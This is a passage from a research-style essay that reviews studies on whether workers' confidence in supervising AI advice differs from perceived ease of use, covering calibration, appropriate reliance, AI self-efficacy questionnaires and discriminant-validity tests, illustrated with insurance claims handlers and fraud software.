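Those who think supervising AI takes a separate kind of confidence can also reply that these studies did not test AI supervision. Most of the systems carried out instructions rather than offering judgments, including payroll software, an accounting package, an online meeting tool and a database of product standards. Two came closer to AI advice: a bank required its analysts to evaluate accounts with a portfolio analyser, and an investment bank introduced software to help analysts build share portfolios. But in both cases the researchers measured intention and use, not appropriate reliance.

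The self-efficacy questions also measured a different ability from overseeing AI. Venkatesh asked employees whether they could complete a job with a software package under various conditions, such as having only the manuals or being able to call someone for help. The UTAUT version asked about the specific system being introduced, so it was not purely a measure of general computer confidence. But the items in both versions vary the help and time available, not how hard it is to judge the output. A handler could answer yes to all of them without considering that a fraud score might be wrong. If a measure should match the task, as Bandura argued, a weak result for this kind of confidence is a poor guide to what oversight self-efficacy would predict.

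The most serious limitation is that none of these studies measured how well people used the system. Venkatesh measured intention but not use. Venkatesh and colleagues measured use as time logged in the system, and Venkatesh and Bala asked people how many hours and minutes a day they spent on it. Time spent on a system does not show how well people use it. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledged in 2003 that researchers often assume use leads to good results but that this "remains to be tested".

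None of this refutes the view as an account of adoption, which is all its proponents set out to explain. But applying their practical advice beyond adoption would be risky. Venkatesh and Davis recommended considering training that raises self-efficacy when people reject a system. If an insurer gave its claims handlers a course that made them more confident, they might well rate the fraud software as easier to use, and use it more. If the course didn't teach them when scores are wrong, they would still send claims to investigators because of a 30% score that should have been 12%, and they might be less inclined to ask a colleague first.

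## The case that accurate self-assessment matters more than confidence

The second rival view comes mostly from research on how people use AI advice. It holds that workers gain from AI when their confidence matches how often they are right. How confident they are matters less, and raising their confidence can do harm. On this view, a course that makes claims handlers more confident helps the insurer only if they were underconfident before.

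Suppose the fraud software labels each claim as fraudulent or genuine and is right 80% of the time. Three handlers know this figure, and each uses whichever answer they think is more likely to be right, their own or the software's.

| Handler | How sure they are | How often they are right | Whose answer they use | Correct decisions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% | 70% | Their own | 70% | 10 points |
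| Underconfident | 60% | 85% | The software's | 80% | 5 points |
| Well calibrated | 70% | 70% | The software's | 80% | None |

Over 1,000 claims, the overconfident handler would make 100 more correct decisions by following the software, and the underconfident handler would make 50 more by ignoring it.

Now suppose a course raises everyone's confidence to at least 85% without improving their judgment. The underconfident handler starts using their own answers and gains five points. The well-calibrated handler does the same and loses ten, while the overconfident handler changes nothing. Overall, the course makes the insurer's decisions worse.

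Misplaced confidence does harm only when it changes whether a worker goes with their own answer or the software's. A handler who is 95% sure and right 85% of the time is also overconfident, but loses no accuracy, because their own answers are still better than the software's.

For the best results, workers who are well calibrated on average also need to tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong, an ability psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. Take a handler who is right on 90% of motor claims and 50% of medical claims, handles equal numbers of each, and feels 70% sure about all of them. Suppose the software is right on 80% of both types. This handler is well calibrated overall and sensibly defers to the software every time, so 80% of decisions are correct. If they could tell which of their answers were likely to be wrong, they would keep their own on motor claims and defer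 on medical ones, and 85% of decisions would be correct.

### People who overestimate themselves

Much of the later research builds on two papers. In the earlier one, *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 online participants multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. After each set of six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. The AI was right on four of the six, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 67%.

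He and colleagues compared people who underestimated, correctly estimated and overestimated their score on the first set:

| | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The people who overestimated themselves followed the AI less often and did much worse, as the theory predicts. But the last row does not fit the theory. This group resisted bad advice the least, even though people who trust their own answers too much should be good at resisting it.

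The method probably explains part of this. He et al. subtracted each person's actual score from their estimate, so a low score was enough to put someone in the overestimating group. Suppose two equally able people both expect four correct answers, but one is unlucky and gets three while the other gets five. The first counts as overestimating and the second as underestimating. With only six questions, luck could account for many of these differences.

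The same problem affects the second part of the experiment. About half the participants took a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among the 87 who took it after misjudging their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated themselves went from 46% correct to 51%, which was not a statistically significant change. Those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%.

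He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial backfired for the underestimators, either by making them overconfident or by putting them off the AI when they saw its mistakes. Chance is a simpler explanation. Both groups moved towards 57%, the average for all participants over the two sets, as they would if luck had helped to sort them into groups. He and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance between everyone who took the tutorial and everyone who did not.

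The later paper, *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), avoids some of this difficulty. Participants predicted other people's incomes and stated their confidence in each prediction before they saw the AI's. Measuring confidence this way suits the problem better, because workers have to decide case by case whether to accept advice. People whose confidence was a better guide to their accuracy relied on the AI more appropriately. Error rates were higher when people were confident in a wrong prediction or unsure of a right one.

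Ma and colleagues measured calibration with the *expected calibration error*. This measure groups a person's answers by how sure they were, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For example, if a handler is 90% sure on 60 claims and right on 75% of them, and 60% sure on another 40 and right on 65%, the gaps are 15 and 5 points. The expected calibration error is then 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

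### Who gains from AI advice

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, ran a larger experiment that separated calibration from ability. The paper appeared first as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper and later in *Management Science*.

The researchers showed 732 online participants 160 photographs of faces. For each one, participants used a slider to state the probability that the person was over 21. Half the people in the photographs were over 21, and the researchers left out anyone close to that age. Participants could win a $5 bonus, and their chance of winning was highest if they reported what they believed. The researchers never told them whether their answers were right.

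The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI prediction on half of the photographs. They told this group that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best, and that its probabilities were well calibrated. The other 239 participants saw no AI predictions.

Caplin and colleagues used the photographs without AI predictions to measure two things about each person:

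- *Ability* was the share of photographs on which the person's answer fell on the correct side of 50%.
- *Calibration* was the gap between the person's average confidence and their ability, with a smaller gap meaning better calibration. An answer of 20% counts as 80% confidence that the person is not over 21.

This measure of calibration can be lower than the expected calibration error, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. The handler with an error of 11 points has an average confidence of 78% and is right on 71% of claims, a gap of 7 points. Caplin and colleagues got similar results with another measure of calibration.

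Without AI, about 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. AI predictions raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%. Even so, 68% of those who saw the predictions did worse than they would have by copying every one.

To find out who gained most, the researchers estimated how the benefit varied with ability and calibration. In percentage points, their result is roughly:

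gain from AI = 6.2 − 2.2 × ability + 1.4 × calibration

People of low ability gained more from working with AI, since they had more to learn from it. At any level of ability, better-calibrated people also gained more. Someone one standard deviation below average in ability and one above average in calibration would gain 9.7 points, while someone with the opposite profile would gain less than 3. Calibration made almost no difference to people who worked without AI, which suggests that it helped people use the AI's advice and was not just a sign of general competence. Adding a short intelligence test to the analysis barely changed the result.

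The estimate for calibration is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.4 points, but the direction of people's errors supports the theory. More confident participants did relatively badly on photographs the AI got right, and less confident participants did relatively badly on photographs it got wrong.

Caplin and colleagues then estimated how inequality would change if everyone were perfectly calibrated. They measured inequality as the gap in predicted accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

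| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual calibration | 5.84 points | 3.86 points |
| Perfect calibration | 5.80 points | 2.30 points |

AI alone reduced the gap by 34%, but would reduce it by 61% if people were perfectly calibrated. The difference arises because people of low ability, who had the most to gain from the AI, also tended to be poorly calibrated.

The 61% figure is a projection. The researchers randomly assigned AI predictions but not calibration, so they assumed that people who became well calibrated would behave like those who already were. The AI was also more accurate than about 94% of participants working alone, so knowing one's own ability mostly meant recognising that the AI was better. Underconfidence would do more harm at an insurer whose experienced handlers outperform its software.

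### Attempts to correct people's confidence

If calibration itself causes the benefit, improving it should improve reliance. Ma and colleagues tested three ways to improve calibration in their second study, which involved no AI. They asked people to consider the opposite of their answer, asked them to treat each prediction as a bet, or gave them feedback on whether they were overconfident or underconfident. Considering the opposite and getting feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy than in a control group. But people found considering the opposite more mentally demanding and liked it less.

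In their third study, Ma and colleagues added AI advice. Calibrating people's confidence improved their performance and made them reject correct advice less often, but it did not make them accept wrong advice less often. An insurer whose handlers ignore good software could benefit from calibrating their confidence, but handlers who approve whatever the software shows would still accept its mistakes.

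Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, had less success with feedback. In the first of two studies, 128 people each made 20 income predictions, and 90.6% of the participants were overconfident. In the second, 159 people each made 20 predictions, learned whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and then made 20 more. Those who worked without AI in the second round became neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Feedback may work only while people are still getting it, but other differences between the two papers could also explain the conflicting results.

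Some participants in the second study became better calibrated when they made their own prediction and then saw the AI's. Cau and Spano think these participants copied the AI's answers and confidence levels uncritically, so their calibration scores improved although they had learned nothing about their own judgment. An insurer could see the same improvement in its handlers and mistake it for better supervision of the AI.

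In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their score on a six-question test. Here too, feedback meant to make people more aware of their own thinking did not significantly improve the accuracy of their predictions. All five groups underestimated their scores on average, by between 0.5 and 0.9 questions. Overconfidence is therefore common in this research but not universal, and an insurer would have to measure whether its own handlers overestimate or underestimate themselves before trying to correct them.

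AI systems can also change people's confidence unintentionally. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, and 40 more alone. During the second stage, people's confidence in their own judgment moved towards the AI's, and the effect lasted into the third. It was weaker among people who learned after each decision whether they had been right. If fraud software always expresses high confidence, handlers may become more certain of their own judgments without getting better at them, especially if they rarely learn how a claim turned out.

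*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) proposes deliberately setting people's confidence, and estimates that this could improve the performance of people working with AI by nearly 50%. The study's 121 participants read short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer 41.2% of the time if they had been unsure and 27.9% if they had been confident. The "nearly 50%" comes from the first rate being 47.6% higher than the second, so it compares how often people accepted correct advice, not how often they ended up with the right answer.

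The researchers also compared decisions that people happened to feel more or less sure about, without changing anyone's confidence, so those decisions may have differed in other ways. Unsure participants also accepted wrong advice more often (43.2%, compared with 20.9% for confident participants). At the study's acceptance rates, if the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, unsure people end up with about 44 correct answers and confident people with 38. If the AI is right in only 40, unsure people get about 51 and confident people 59. To gain in both situations, the insurer would have to lower confidence when the software is right and raise it when the software is wrong, but an insurer that could tell the two apart wouldn't need the handlers' judgment.

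### AI literacy and self-assessment

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that people who know more about AI do not judge their AI-assisted work more accurately. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of people working without AI solved 9.5 on average.

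Their confidence in individual answers was not much more informative. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, confidence would be higher for the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own AI literacy in three areas: technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. They report in the abstract that people with higher AI literacy assessed themselves less accurately, but the detailed results support this only for technical understanding. Its correlation with overestimation was 0.21, so it accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people. The correlations for critical appraisal and practical application were 0.10 and 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The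 researchers advise caution because the correlations are small. Since people rated their own literacy, the result may also reflect a general tendency to rate oneself highly.

Critical appraisal is the closest of the three to oversight self-efficacy. People who rated themselves highly on it were more confident in their answers (a correlation of 0.25) but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This fits the view that confidence can rise without becoming more accurate. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, study co-author Robin Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

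To check whether participants had not bothered to assess themselves, Fernandes and colleagues promised extra money for accurate estimates in a second study. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of this research, reports that people using AI overestimated their scores across both studies. Koch argues that people judge their ability partly by the quality of their work, which AI can improve without improving their understanding. Koch also warns that the direct evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks.

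### From answering questions to supervising AI

Most of these studies measured people's confidence in their own answers, whereas oversight self-efficacy concerns judging the AI's answers. A handler choosing between two verdicts has to estimate both how likely they are to be right and how likely the software is to be right. The worked cases assumed that everyone knew the software was right 80% of the time. If a handler is 85% sure and right 85% of the time, but wrongly believes the software is right 95% of the time, they will defer to it. Their accuracy will fall from 85% to 80%, the same loss as the underconfident handler's, even though they know their own ability perfectly. Knowing their own ability also wouldn't tell them that a fraud score was misleading, as in the earlier example.

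Fernandes and colleagues' study comes closer to supervision, because participants judged answers they had produced with an AI, and many said they had just copied its answers. Participants also thought that ChatGPT alone would solve 17.7 of the 20 problems, but it averaged 13.7. They may therefore have overestimated their own scores largely because they overestimated the AI. That error would be much closer to the kind a supervisor needs to avoid.

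The findings apply best to tasks where workers reach their own verdict before seeing the AI's, as a claims handler might when deciding whether a claim is fraudulent. They apply less well when workers have no answer of their own, as when a handler checks a summary written by a language model. The handler then has no confidence in an answer to calibrate, and instead needs an accurate sense of how well they notice mistakes. If 20 of 200 summaries leave out something important, a handler who thinks they catch 90% of such omissions expects to miss 2. If they actually catch 60%, they miss 8 and may see no reason to ask for a second reader.

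The argument about calibration applies to this belief as well, even though most of the experiments did not measure it. A questionnaire that asks only how confident workers are cannot show whether their confidence is accurate. Two handlers could both report 90% confidence in catching omissions when one catches 90% and the other 60%. An insurer could tell them apart by planting errors in a sample of summaries, asking handlers beforehand how many they expect to find, and comparing that with how many they find.

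An insurer may still learn little about adoption from how accurately workers assess themselves. In these experiments the researchers decided who would see AI advice, so the results do not show whether well-calibrated workers are more willing to adopt a tool. A course that raised confidence could be worthwhile for an underconfident handler who would supervise the software well but might otherwise avoid it altogether.

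## Whether existing questionnaires separate the two beliefs

One of the six items in Davis's questionnaire for perceived ease of use is about whether it is easy to get a system "to do what I want it to do". A widely used questionnaire for AI self-efficacy has an item about whether it is easy to get AI products "to do what I want them to do". The two items differ only in the technology they name, so anyone who answers both carefully will give nearly the same answer.

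Two questionnaires can share an item and still measure different beliefs. Whether they do depends on their other items and on whether people answer the two questionnaires differently in practice. Current AI self-efficacy questionnaires contain almost nothing about judging output. When the best-known one was validated in several countries, it was mostly compared with measures other than ease of use.

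### The AI Self-Efficacy Scale

Wang and Chuang (2024), in *Artificial intelligence self-efficacy*, developed the AI Self-Efficacy Scale from 314 responses. People rate its 22 items from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Wang and Chuang thought that older technology scales did not suit AI because those scales left out its particular features, such as human-like design. The rationale for measuring oversight self-efficacy is different, namely that AI makes errors that are hard to see.

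The scale has four dimensions, which Sadri Damirchi, Ghahremanloo and Khakdal Gojebagloo (2025), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Artificial Intelligence User Self-Efficacy Scale*, define roughly as follows:

- *Assistance*: how useful people find AI for their tasks.
- *Anthropomorphic interaction*: how human-like AI seems to them.
- *Comfort with AI*: how they feel when they interact with it.
- *Technological skills*: their background knowledge and their confidence in using AI.

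Only the last is plainly about the person's own ability. Assistance is close to perceived usefulness, which Akben and Dong keep apart from self-efficacy.

Four later studies quote 13 of the 22 items between them: Aydın, Dadandı and colleagues (2026), in *Turkish adaptation of the Artificial Intelligence Self-Efficacy Scale (AISES)*; Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*; Leong, Li and Chen (2025), in *The Relationship Between Career Adaptability and Work Engagement Among Young Chinese Workers*; and *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*. Sorted by what they ask about, those 13 look like this:

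| Subject of the item | Items | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort or absence of worry | 6 | I feel very relaxed when I interact with AI |
| Usefulness | 3 | AI saves me a lot of time |
| Knowledge or ability to learn | 2 | AI jargon does not baffle me |
| Ease of use | 1 | It is easy to get AI to do what I want |
| Vividness of the interaction | 1 | Interacting with AI is very vivid |
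| Judging AI output | 0 | |

The other nine items belong to the same four dimensions, so they are unlikely to change this conclusion much. Of the 13 items, the two closest to the subject of error are about not worrying that one might press the wrong button and cause risks or damage, so they concern the user's mistakes, not the AI's. A claims handler could have no such worry and still accept a misleading 30% fraud score without questioning it.

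*The Associations of AI Literacy, AI Self-Efficacy and AI Attitudes*, a study of nursing students, describes the scale as covering conceptual understanding, practical application, critical evaluation, and ethical and responsible use. These are not Wang and Chuang's dimensions, and anyone who relied on that description would think the students had rated their ability to evaluate AI output.

The dimensions also vary between samples. Aydın and colleagues found all four among 610 trainee teachers in Turkey, and Sadri Damirchi and colleagues found them among 340 Iranian adults. But in *Validity and reliability of artificial intelligence self efficacy*, a study of 734 Chinese college students, comfort and technological skills merged into a single dimension, and one of the assistance items did not fit any dimension. Leong and colleagues surveyed 311 Chinese workers aged 18 to 25 with 17 of the items,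 dropped eight that performed poorly, and found two dimensions, comfort and technological skills.

That shorter version kept the item about ease, which Leong and colleagues give as an example of a self-efficacy item. The item does not clearly belong to any one dimension, though. Wang and Chuang's scale puts it under assistance. In the Turkish data, people's answers to this item and the one about saving time were more alike than the assistance dimension alone could explain, and the statistical model fitted better with an extra link between the two. Leong and colleagues had to allow a similar link with an item about feeling comfortable. The item therefore overlapped with usefulness in one sample and with comfort in the other. Neither study included Davis's items, so neither could show whether it belongs with them.

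### Literacy scales and short scales for employees

*Meta-Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale* (Carolus and Koch, 2023) lists 34 abilities, and people rate their own level of each from 0 to 10. Despite the word "literacy" in the title, every item measures a belief about one's own ability, so the questionnaire is closer to Bandura's idea of self-efficacy than most of Wang and Chuang's questionnaire is.

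Its items cover a very wide range. One is about operating AI applications, five are about getting some benefit from them, and three are about controlling one's feelings. Another 19 cover matters such as programming AI, keeping up with new developments and telling an AI from a human. The other six come close to judgment. Two are about assessing the limitations, advantages and disadvantages of using AI, one is about ethical considerations in deciding whether to use data an AI provides, and three are about AI's influence on one's decisions. None is about noticing that an answer is wrong. The six items that Carolus and Koch label "AI Self-Efficacy" come no closer to judgment, because they are about solving problems and keeping up to date.

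Another problem is that high scores on two of the three items on influence are a sign of resistance to AI, which helps only when the AI is wrong. One reads "I don't let AI influence me in my decisions", and the other is about being able to prevent such influence. In the earlier example of 40 disputed claims, a handler who never switched to the AI's answer could honestly give themselves 10 out of 10 on the first item, yet would get fewer claims right than one who always switched. The third item, about realising when AI is influencing one's decisions, is better because a person can realise this and then accept or reject the influence. Koch and Carolus (2024), in *MAILS*, cut the questionnaire to ten items and kept the one about preventing influence.

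The item that comes closest to measuring confidence in supervising AI is in the 12-item Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale, which Wu and colleagues used alongside the AI Self-Efficacy Scale. People rate whether they can "evaluate the capabilities and limitations" of an AI product after using it for a while. This involves judging AI, but it covers the product as a whole, while a handler has to judge one score at a time. The item is also useful only if using a product reveals its limitations, which is doubtful when missed frauds go unnoticed.

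Employee surveys often use much shorter scales. *Techno-stress and teaching innovation among university teachers in the intelligent era* uses a six-item computer self-efficacy scale, changing only "computer" to "AI tools". This is a sensible way to keep results comparable with older research, but the adapted scale also omits whatever the computer scale left out. The sample item is about trusting one's ability to solve technical difficulties, so it doesn't cover recognizing a misleading fraud score, which causes no technical difficulty.

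Akben and Dong also define AI self-efficacy more broadly than they measure it. Their definition includes critical evaluation and sound judgment, but they measured it with items such as feeling "confident in using AI in my daily work". A handler who approves every score could sincerely agree with that. Their finding that AI self-efficacy is lower in very simple and very complex jobs is therefore about confidence in using AI generally, and may not hold for confidence in supervising it.

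A five-item scale from 2026 is about confidence in learning AI, which is a different task again.

### How researchers test whether two scales differ

Researchers usually check whether two questionnaires measure different things with one of two tests.

The *Fornell-Larcker test* uses each scale's average variance extracted, which is the share of the variation in answers to the scale's items that comes from what the items have in common. Two scales pass if this share is higher for each of them than the square of the correlation between them.

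Suppose a self-efficacy scale and an ease-of-use scale each have an average variance extracted of 0.75, and the correlation between them is 0.80. They pass the Fornell-Larcker test because the squared correlation, 0.64, is less than 0.75. The two beliefs would count as distinct under this test even though the scales share 64% of their variance. In this case, any correlation up to about 0.86 would pass. The more closely the items within each scale are related, the higher the correlation between the scales can be and still pass.

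The *heterotrait-monotrait ratio* (HTMT) compares items directly. Researchers take the average correlation between items from different scales and divide it by the typical correlation between items from the same scale:

HTMT = average correlation across scales ÷ √(average within scale A × average within scale B)

A common rule is that the result should be below 0.85. If all the items in the example are equally good, two items from the same scale correlate at 0.75, and two items from different scales correlate at 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. The ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80, so the scales pass this test too. It is somewhat stricter than the Fornell-Larcker test, since a correlation of 0.86 between the scales would fail it but pass Fornell-Larcker.

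Leong and colleagues used a more lenient standard, accepting two scales as distinct if the 95% confidence interval for their correlation did not include 1. With a large enough sample, almost any two scales that are not identical would pass this test. In their survey, work engagement and intrinsic job satisfaction, neither of which concerns AI, passed with a correlation of 0.85 (95% CI 0.80 to 0.89), although they shared 72% of their variance. Elsewhere in the same paper, Leong and colleagues merged two parts of the work engagement scale because a correlation of 0.88 showed a severe lack of discriminant validity.

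Passing any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that an employer needs both questionnaires, and failing one is not conclusive evidence that the two beliefs are the same. Handlers who have used the fraud software for a year will tend to find it easier to use than newcomers do, and they may also be more confident about supervising it. The two beliefs could then correlate very highly across the department even if they are about different things.

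An experiment could avoid this problem by changing one belief at a time. If the insurer improves the screen layout, handlers should rate the software as easier to use, but they have no new reason to trust their own judgment of its scores. If the insurer tells them that only 12% of claims scored at 30% prove fraudulent, their confidence in interpreting that score should change, but the software takes as many clicks as before. If ratings of ease and confidence changed together in both cases, the argument that they measure separate beliefs would be much weaker.

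### What the validation studies compared

Aydın and colleagues tested discriminant validity only among the four dimensions of the AI Self-Efficacy Scale. All the correlations were below 0.75 and all the HTMT ratios were below 0.85, which is reasonable evidence that finding AI useful differs from feeling relaxed around it. The study did not measure ease of use, so these results have no bearing on it. The assistance dimension had an average variance extracted of 0.63. An ease-of-use scale with the same average variance extracted could correlate with it at 0.79 and still pass the Fornell-Larcker test.

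Leong and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Sadri Damirchi and colleagues did not measure ease of use. Sadri Damirchi and colleagues mention it among the subjects researchers could later study with the scale. Wang and Chuang report that their scale has discriminant validity, but the outside measure they highlight is motivated learning behaviour, which correlated positively with the scale.

So none of these four later studies includes the correlation that matters most here, between AI self-efficacy and perceived ease of use. The nearest equivalents are the UTAUT correlations of about 0.3 between computer self-efficacy and effort expectancy. These may be a poor guide to AI scales, because the AI Self-Efficacy Scale, unlike the computer scale, includes an item that could have come from Davis's questionnaire and several about feeling at ease. One overlapping item has little effect on the total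 score of the 22-item scale, but it has more effect in a nine-item version such as the one Leong and colleagues used.

The comparisons that researchers did make raise doubts about what the scale measures. Sadri Damirchi and colleagues gave their participants a second questionnaire about motives for using AI. Averaging their published correlations shows how strongly the four dimensions of AI self-efficacy are related to each other and to three of those motives:

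| Four dimensions of AI self-efficacy compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Each other | 0.56 |
| Expectation of success with AI | 0.62 |
| Usefulness of AI | 0.59 |
| Intrinsic value of using AI | 0.61 |

Sadri Damirchi and colleagues treat these correlations as support for the scale, since people who feel capable of using AI should also be more motivated to use it. That is reasonable, but the scale's four parts correlate as strongly with outside measures as with each other. The total score may therefore reflect a generally favourable view of AI as much as any particular belief about oneself.

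Aydın and colleagues' results also suggest this. AI self-efficacy had a correlation of 0.59 with positive attitudes to AI, measured with items such as "I am impressed by what Artificial Intelligence can do", but only 0.25 with self-rated AI literacy. In that sample, the self-efficacy scale shared about 35% of its variance with enthusiasm, which does little to qualify someone to supervise AI, and 6% with what people thought they knew. Wu and colleagues used the same self-efficacy and literacy scales with 400 undergraduates in China and found a correlation of 0.52, or 27% of the variance. Differences in translation or in the students' experience might explain such a large gap, but the gap makes it hard to know how closely confidence and knowledge are related.

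The scale also overlaps with measures of anxiety. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.48 between AI self-efficacy and AI anxiety, which they interpreted as anxiety reducing students' confidence. Some of the correlation probably comes from the wording of the items. A student who agrees that learning to use AI makes them anxious is unlikely to agree that they feel very relaxed when they interact with it, whatever they think of their abilities.

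The layout of Wu and colleagues' questionnaires could also have affected the results. Each section had a label naming what it measured, and the sections always came in the same order. Such labels may prompt people to answer consistently within a section, which would make each scale look more coherent, and more distinct from the others, than if the researchers had mixed the items.

In a second Turkish validation, *Adaptation and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence Self-Efficacy Scale*, Baltacı and Ersöz (2026) found a weak negative correlation between scores on the scale and answers to a single question about how much people use AI. This is a strange result for a validity check, since one would expect people who are confident in using AI to use it more, although a single question is a crude measure of use.

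### Self-ratings and tests of knowledge

Self-efficacy is a belief, so asking people about it is the right way to measure it. Literacy consists of knowledge and skills, but the two literacy scales described above rely on self-ratings, so they measure something close to self-efficacy. Part of the correlation between literacy and self-efficacy in Wu and colleagues' data could exist because students rated how good they are with AI on both measures.

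A test question has a right or wrong answer. One example is "The software gave 100 claims a 30% chance of fraud, and 12 of them were fraudulent. Did it overstate the risk or understate it?" A claims handler might get this wrong and still strongly agree that they can evaluate the limitations of an AI product. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, too, people who rated their critical appraisal higher tended to be more confident, but their judgment was no better.

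Researchers who compare self-ratings with test scores need more than the correlation, which can show that the ratings put people in the right order but not that they are accurate. Suppose three handlers score 40, 50 and 60 out of 100 on a test of AI knowledge and rate their own knowledge at 70, 80 and 90. The ratings rise in step with the scores, so the correlation is a perfect 1, but all three handlers overrate themselves by 30 points. The right order may be enough for choosing whom to train first, but research on calibration suggests that accurate confidence matters for relying on AI well.

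A handler can explain what a miscalibrated score is on a knowledge test and still miss one late in the afternoon with 30 claims in the queue. Only a test with planted errors would reveal that. An insurer that measured belief, knowledge and performance separately could see, for instance, that a handler understood the software but missed half the planted errors. That handler would probably gain little from more teaching about probability and might gain more from a lighter workload.

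### What items about oversight could look like

A questionnaire for oversight self-efficacy would need items about specific judgments made under stated conditions. The five items below are unvalidated examples for insurance claims handlers.

*You have five minutes for each claim and can open the original documents. How sure are you, from 0 (cannot do it) to 100 (certain I can do it), that you could:*

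1. notice that an AI summary gives the wrong date for an accident?
2. notice that an AI summary leaves out a witness who contradicts the claimant?
3. tell when a fraud score is much too high or too low for the type of claim?
4. accept a fraud score that surprises you when the documents support it?
5. overrule a fraud score and defend your decision to your manager?

The second task is harder than the first, in line with Bandura's advice to ask about tasks of rising difficulty. The fourth is included because people who think they should distrust everything would score highest on a questionnaire with only items about catching mistakes. The fifth reflects Sterz and colleagues' example of overseers who doubt that they could justify an override. A finished questionnaire might have to split this item, since some people are good at spotting a bad score but dread arguing about it.

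None of the items mentions effort or ease, so their wording does not overlap with ease of use. Handlers should also be able to answer that they have no basis for judging, so that they don't base their answers on their general comfort with computers.

Researchers could test whether these items measure something new by mixing them with Davis's six and giving both sets to the same handlers for two tools. One tool would be easy to operate but hard to check, and the other would be awkward to operate but easy to check. Handlers who hold two separate beliefs should rate the first tool higher for ease and the second higher for confidence. The researchers could then set the first four tasks as exercises with planted errors and compare each handler's confidence with their results.

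## Whether confidence predicts adoption beyond ease of use

If confidence affects adoption in its own right, the more confident of two claims handlers who find the fraud software equally easy and useful should use it more. Researchers can check this by estimating an equation such as

use = *a* × usefulness + *b* × ease of use + *c* × confidence

where *c* is the direct effect of confidence. For ordinary office software, published data suggest a direct effect on intention of only about 0.1.

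Handlers who have used the software for months may be confident because they have used it, so a convincing test would measure confidence before handlers start using it. It would also measure both their willingness to use the software and their actual use. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026), a review of 197 articles, separates employees' willingness to use AI from how often and how intensively they use it, because people who are willing and have signed up for a tool may still hardly use it.

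Each of the AI surveys discussed here lacks at least one part of this test.

### Two surveys at one university

Akben and Dong surveyed 306 faculty and staff at a private US university in the summer of 2023 and 246 in the summer of 2025. They asked three questions each about AI self-efficacy, "readiness" to adopt AI, and how often people used AI at work, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Between the surveys, average use rose from 1.81 to 3.06 and average self-efficacy from 2.49 to 3.24.

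Self-efficacy predicted use both directly and through readiness:

| Path | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy to readiness | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Readiness to use | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Self-efficacy to use, through readiness | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Self-efficacy to use, directly | 0.21 | 0.40 |

The third row is the product of the first two. In 2023, most of the link between self-efficacy and use ran through readiness, but by 2025 the direct path was slightly larger than the indirect one. The estimates control for age, race, tenure, academic role, job complexity and the number of ways people had learned about AI.

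These direct paths control for readiness but not for ease of use, which Akben and Dong did not measure. An employee who finds AI easy to use would probably also feel confident using it, so the paths could partly or wholly reflect ease of use.

Readiness is also hard to tell apart from intention. Akben and Dong define it as being prepared in thought, feeling and intention to make AI part of one's work, but they measure it with three items about whether people intend, plan or are preparing to use AI. They acknowledge the two concepts are close. If readiness is intention, the direct path means confident people reported more use than their intentions alone would predict. Even that is uncertain, because self-efficacy and readiness correlated at 0.84 in 2025, and when two predictors are so closely related, small differences in the data can shift the estimated effect from one to the other.

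Similar question wording probably accounts for some of the link between self-efficacy and use. One self-efficacy item is about feeling confident using AI "in my daily work", and one usage question asks how often people interact with generative AI in their daily work. Someone who never uses AI at work has little reason to agree with the self-efficacy item.

Akben and Dong mainly studied job complexity. In both surveys, AI self-efficacy peaked at slightly below average complexity and then fell. They estimate that people whose jobs were one standard deviation more complex than average scored about 0.2 points below the peak in 2023 and 0.3 points below it in 2025, on a five-point scale. For people whose jobs were one standard deviation simpler than average, the gap was less than 0.05 points, and the upward slope at that end was not statistically significant. There is therefore much better evidence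 for lower confidence in complex jobs than in simple ones.

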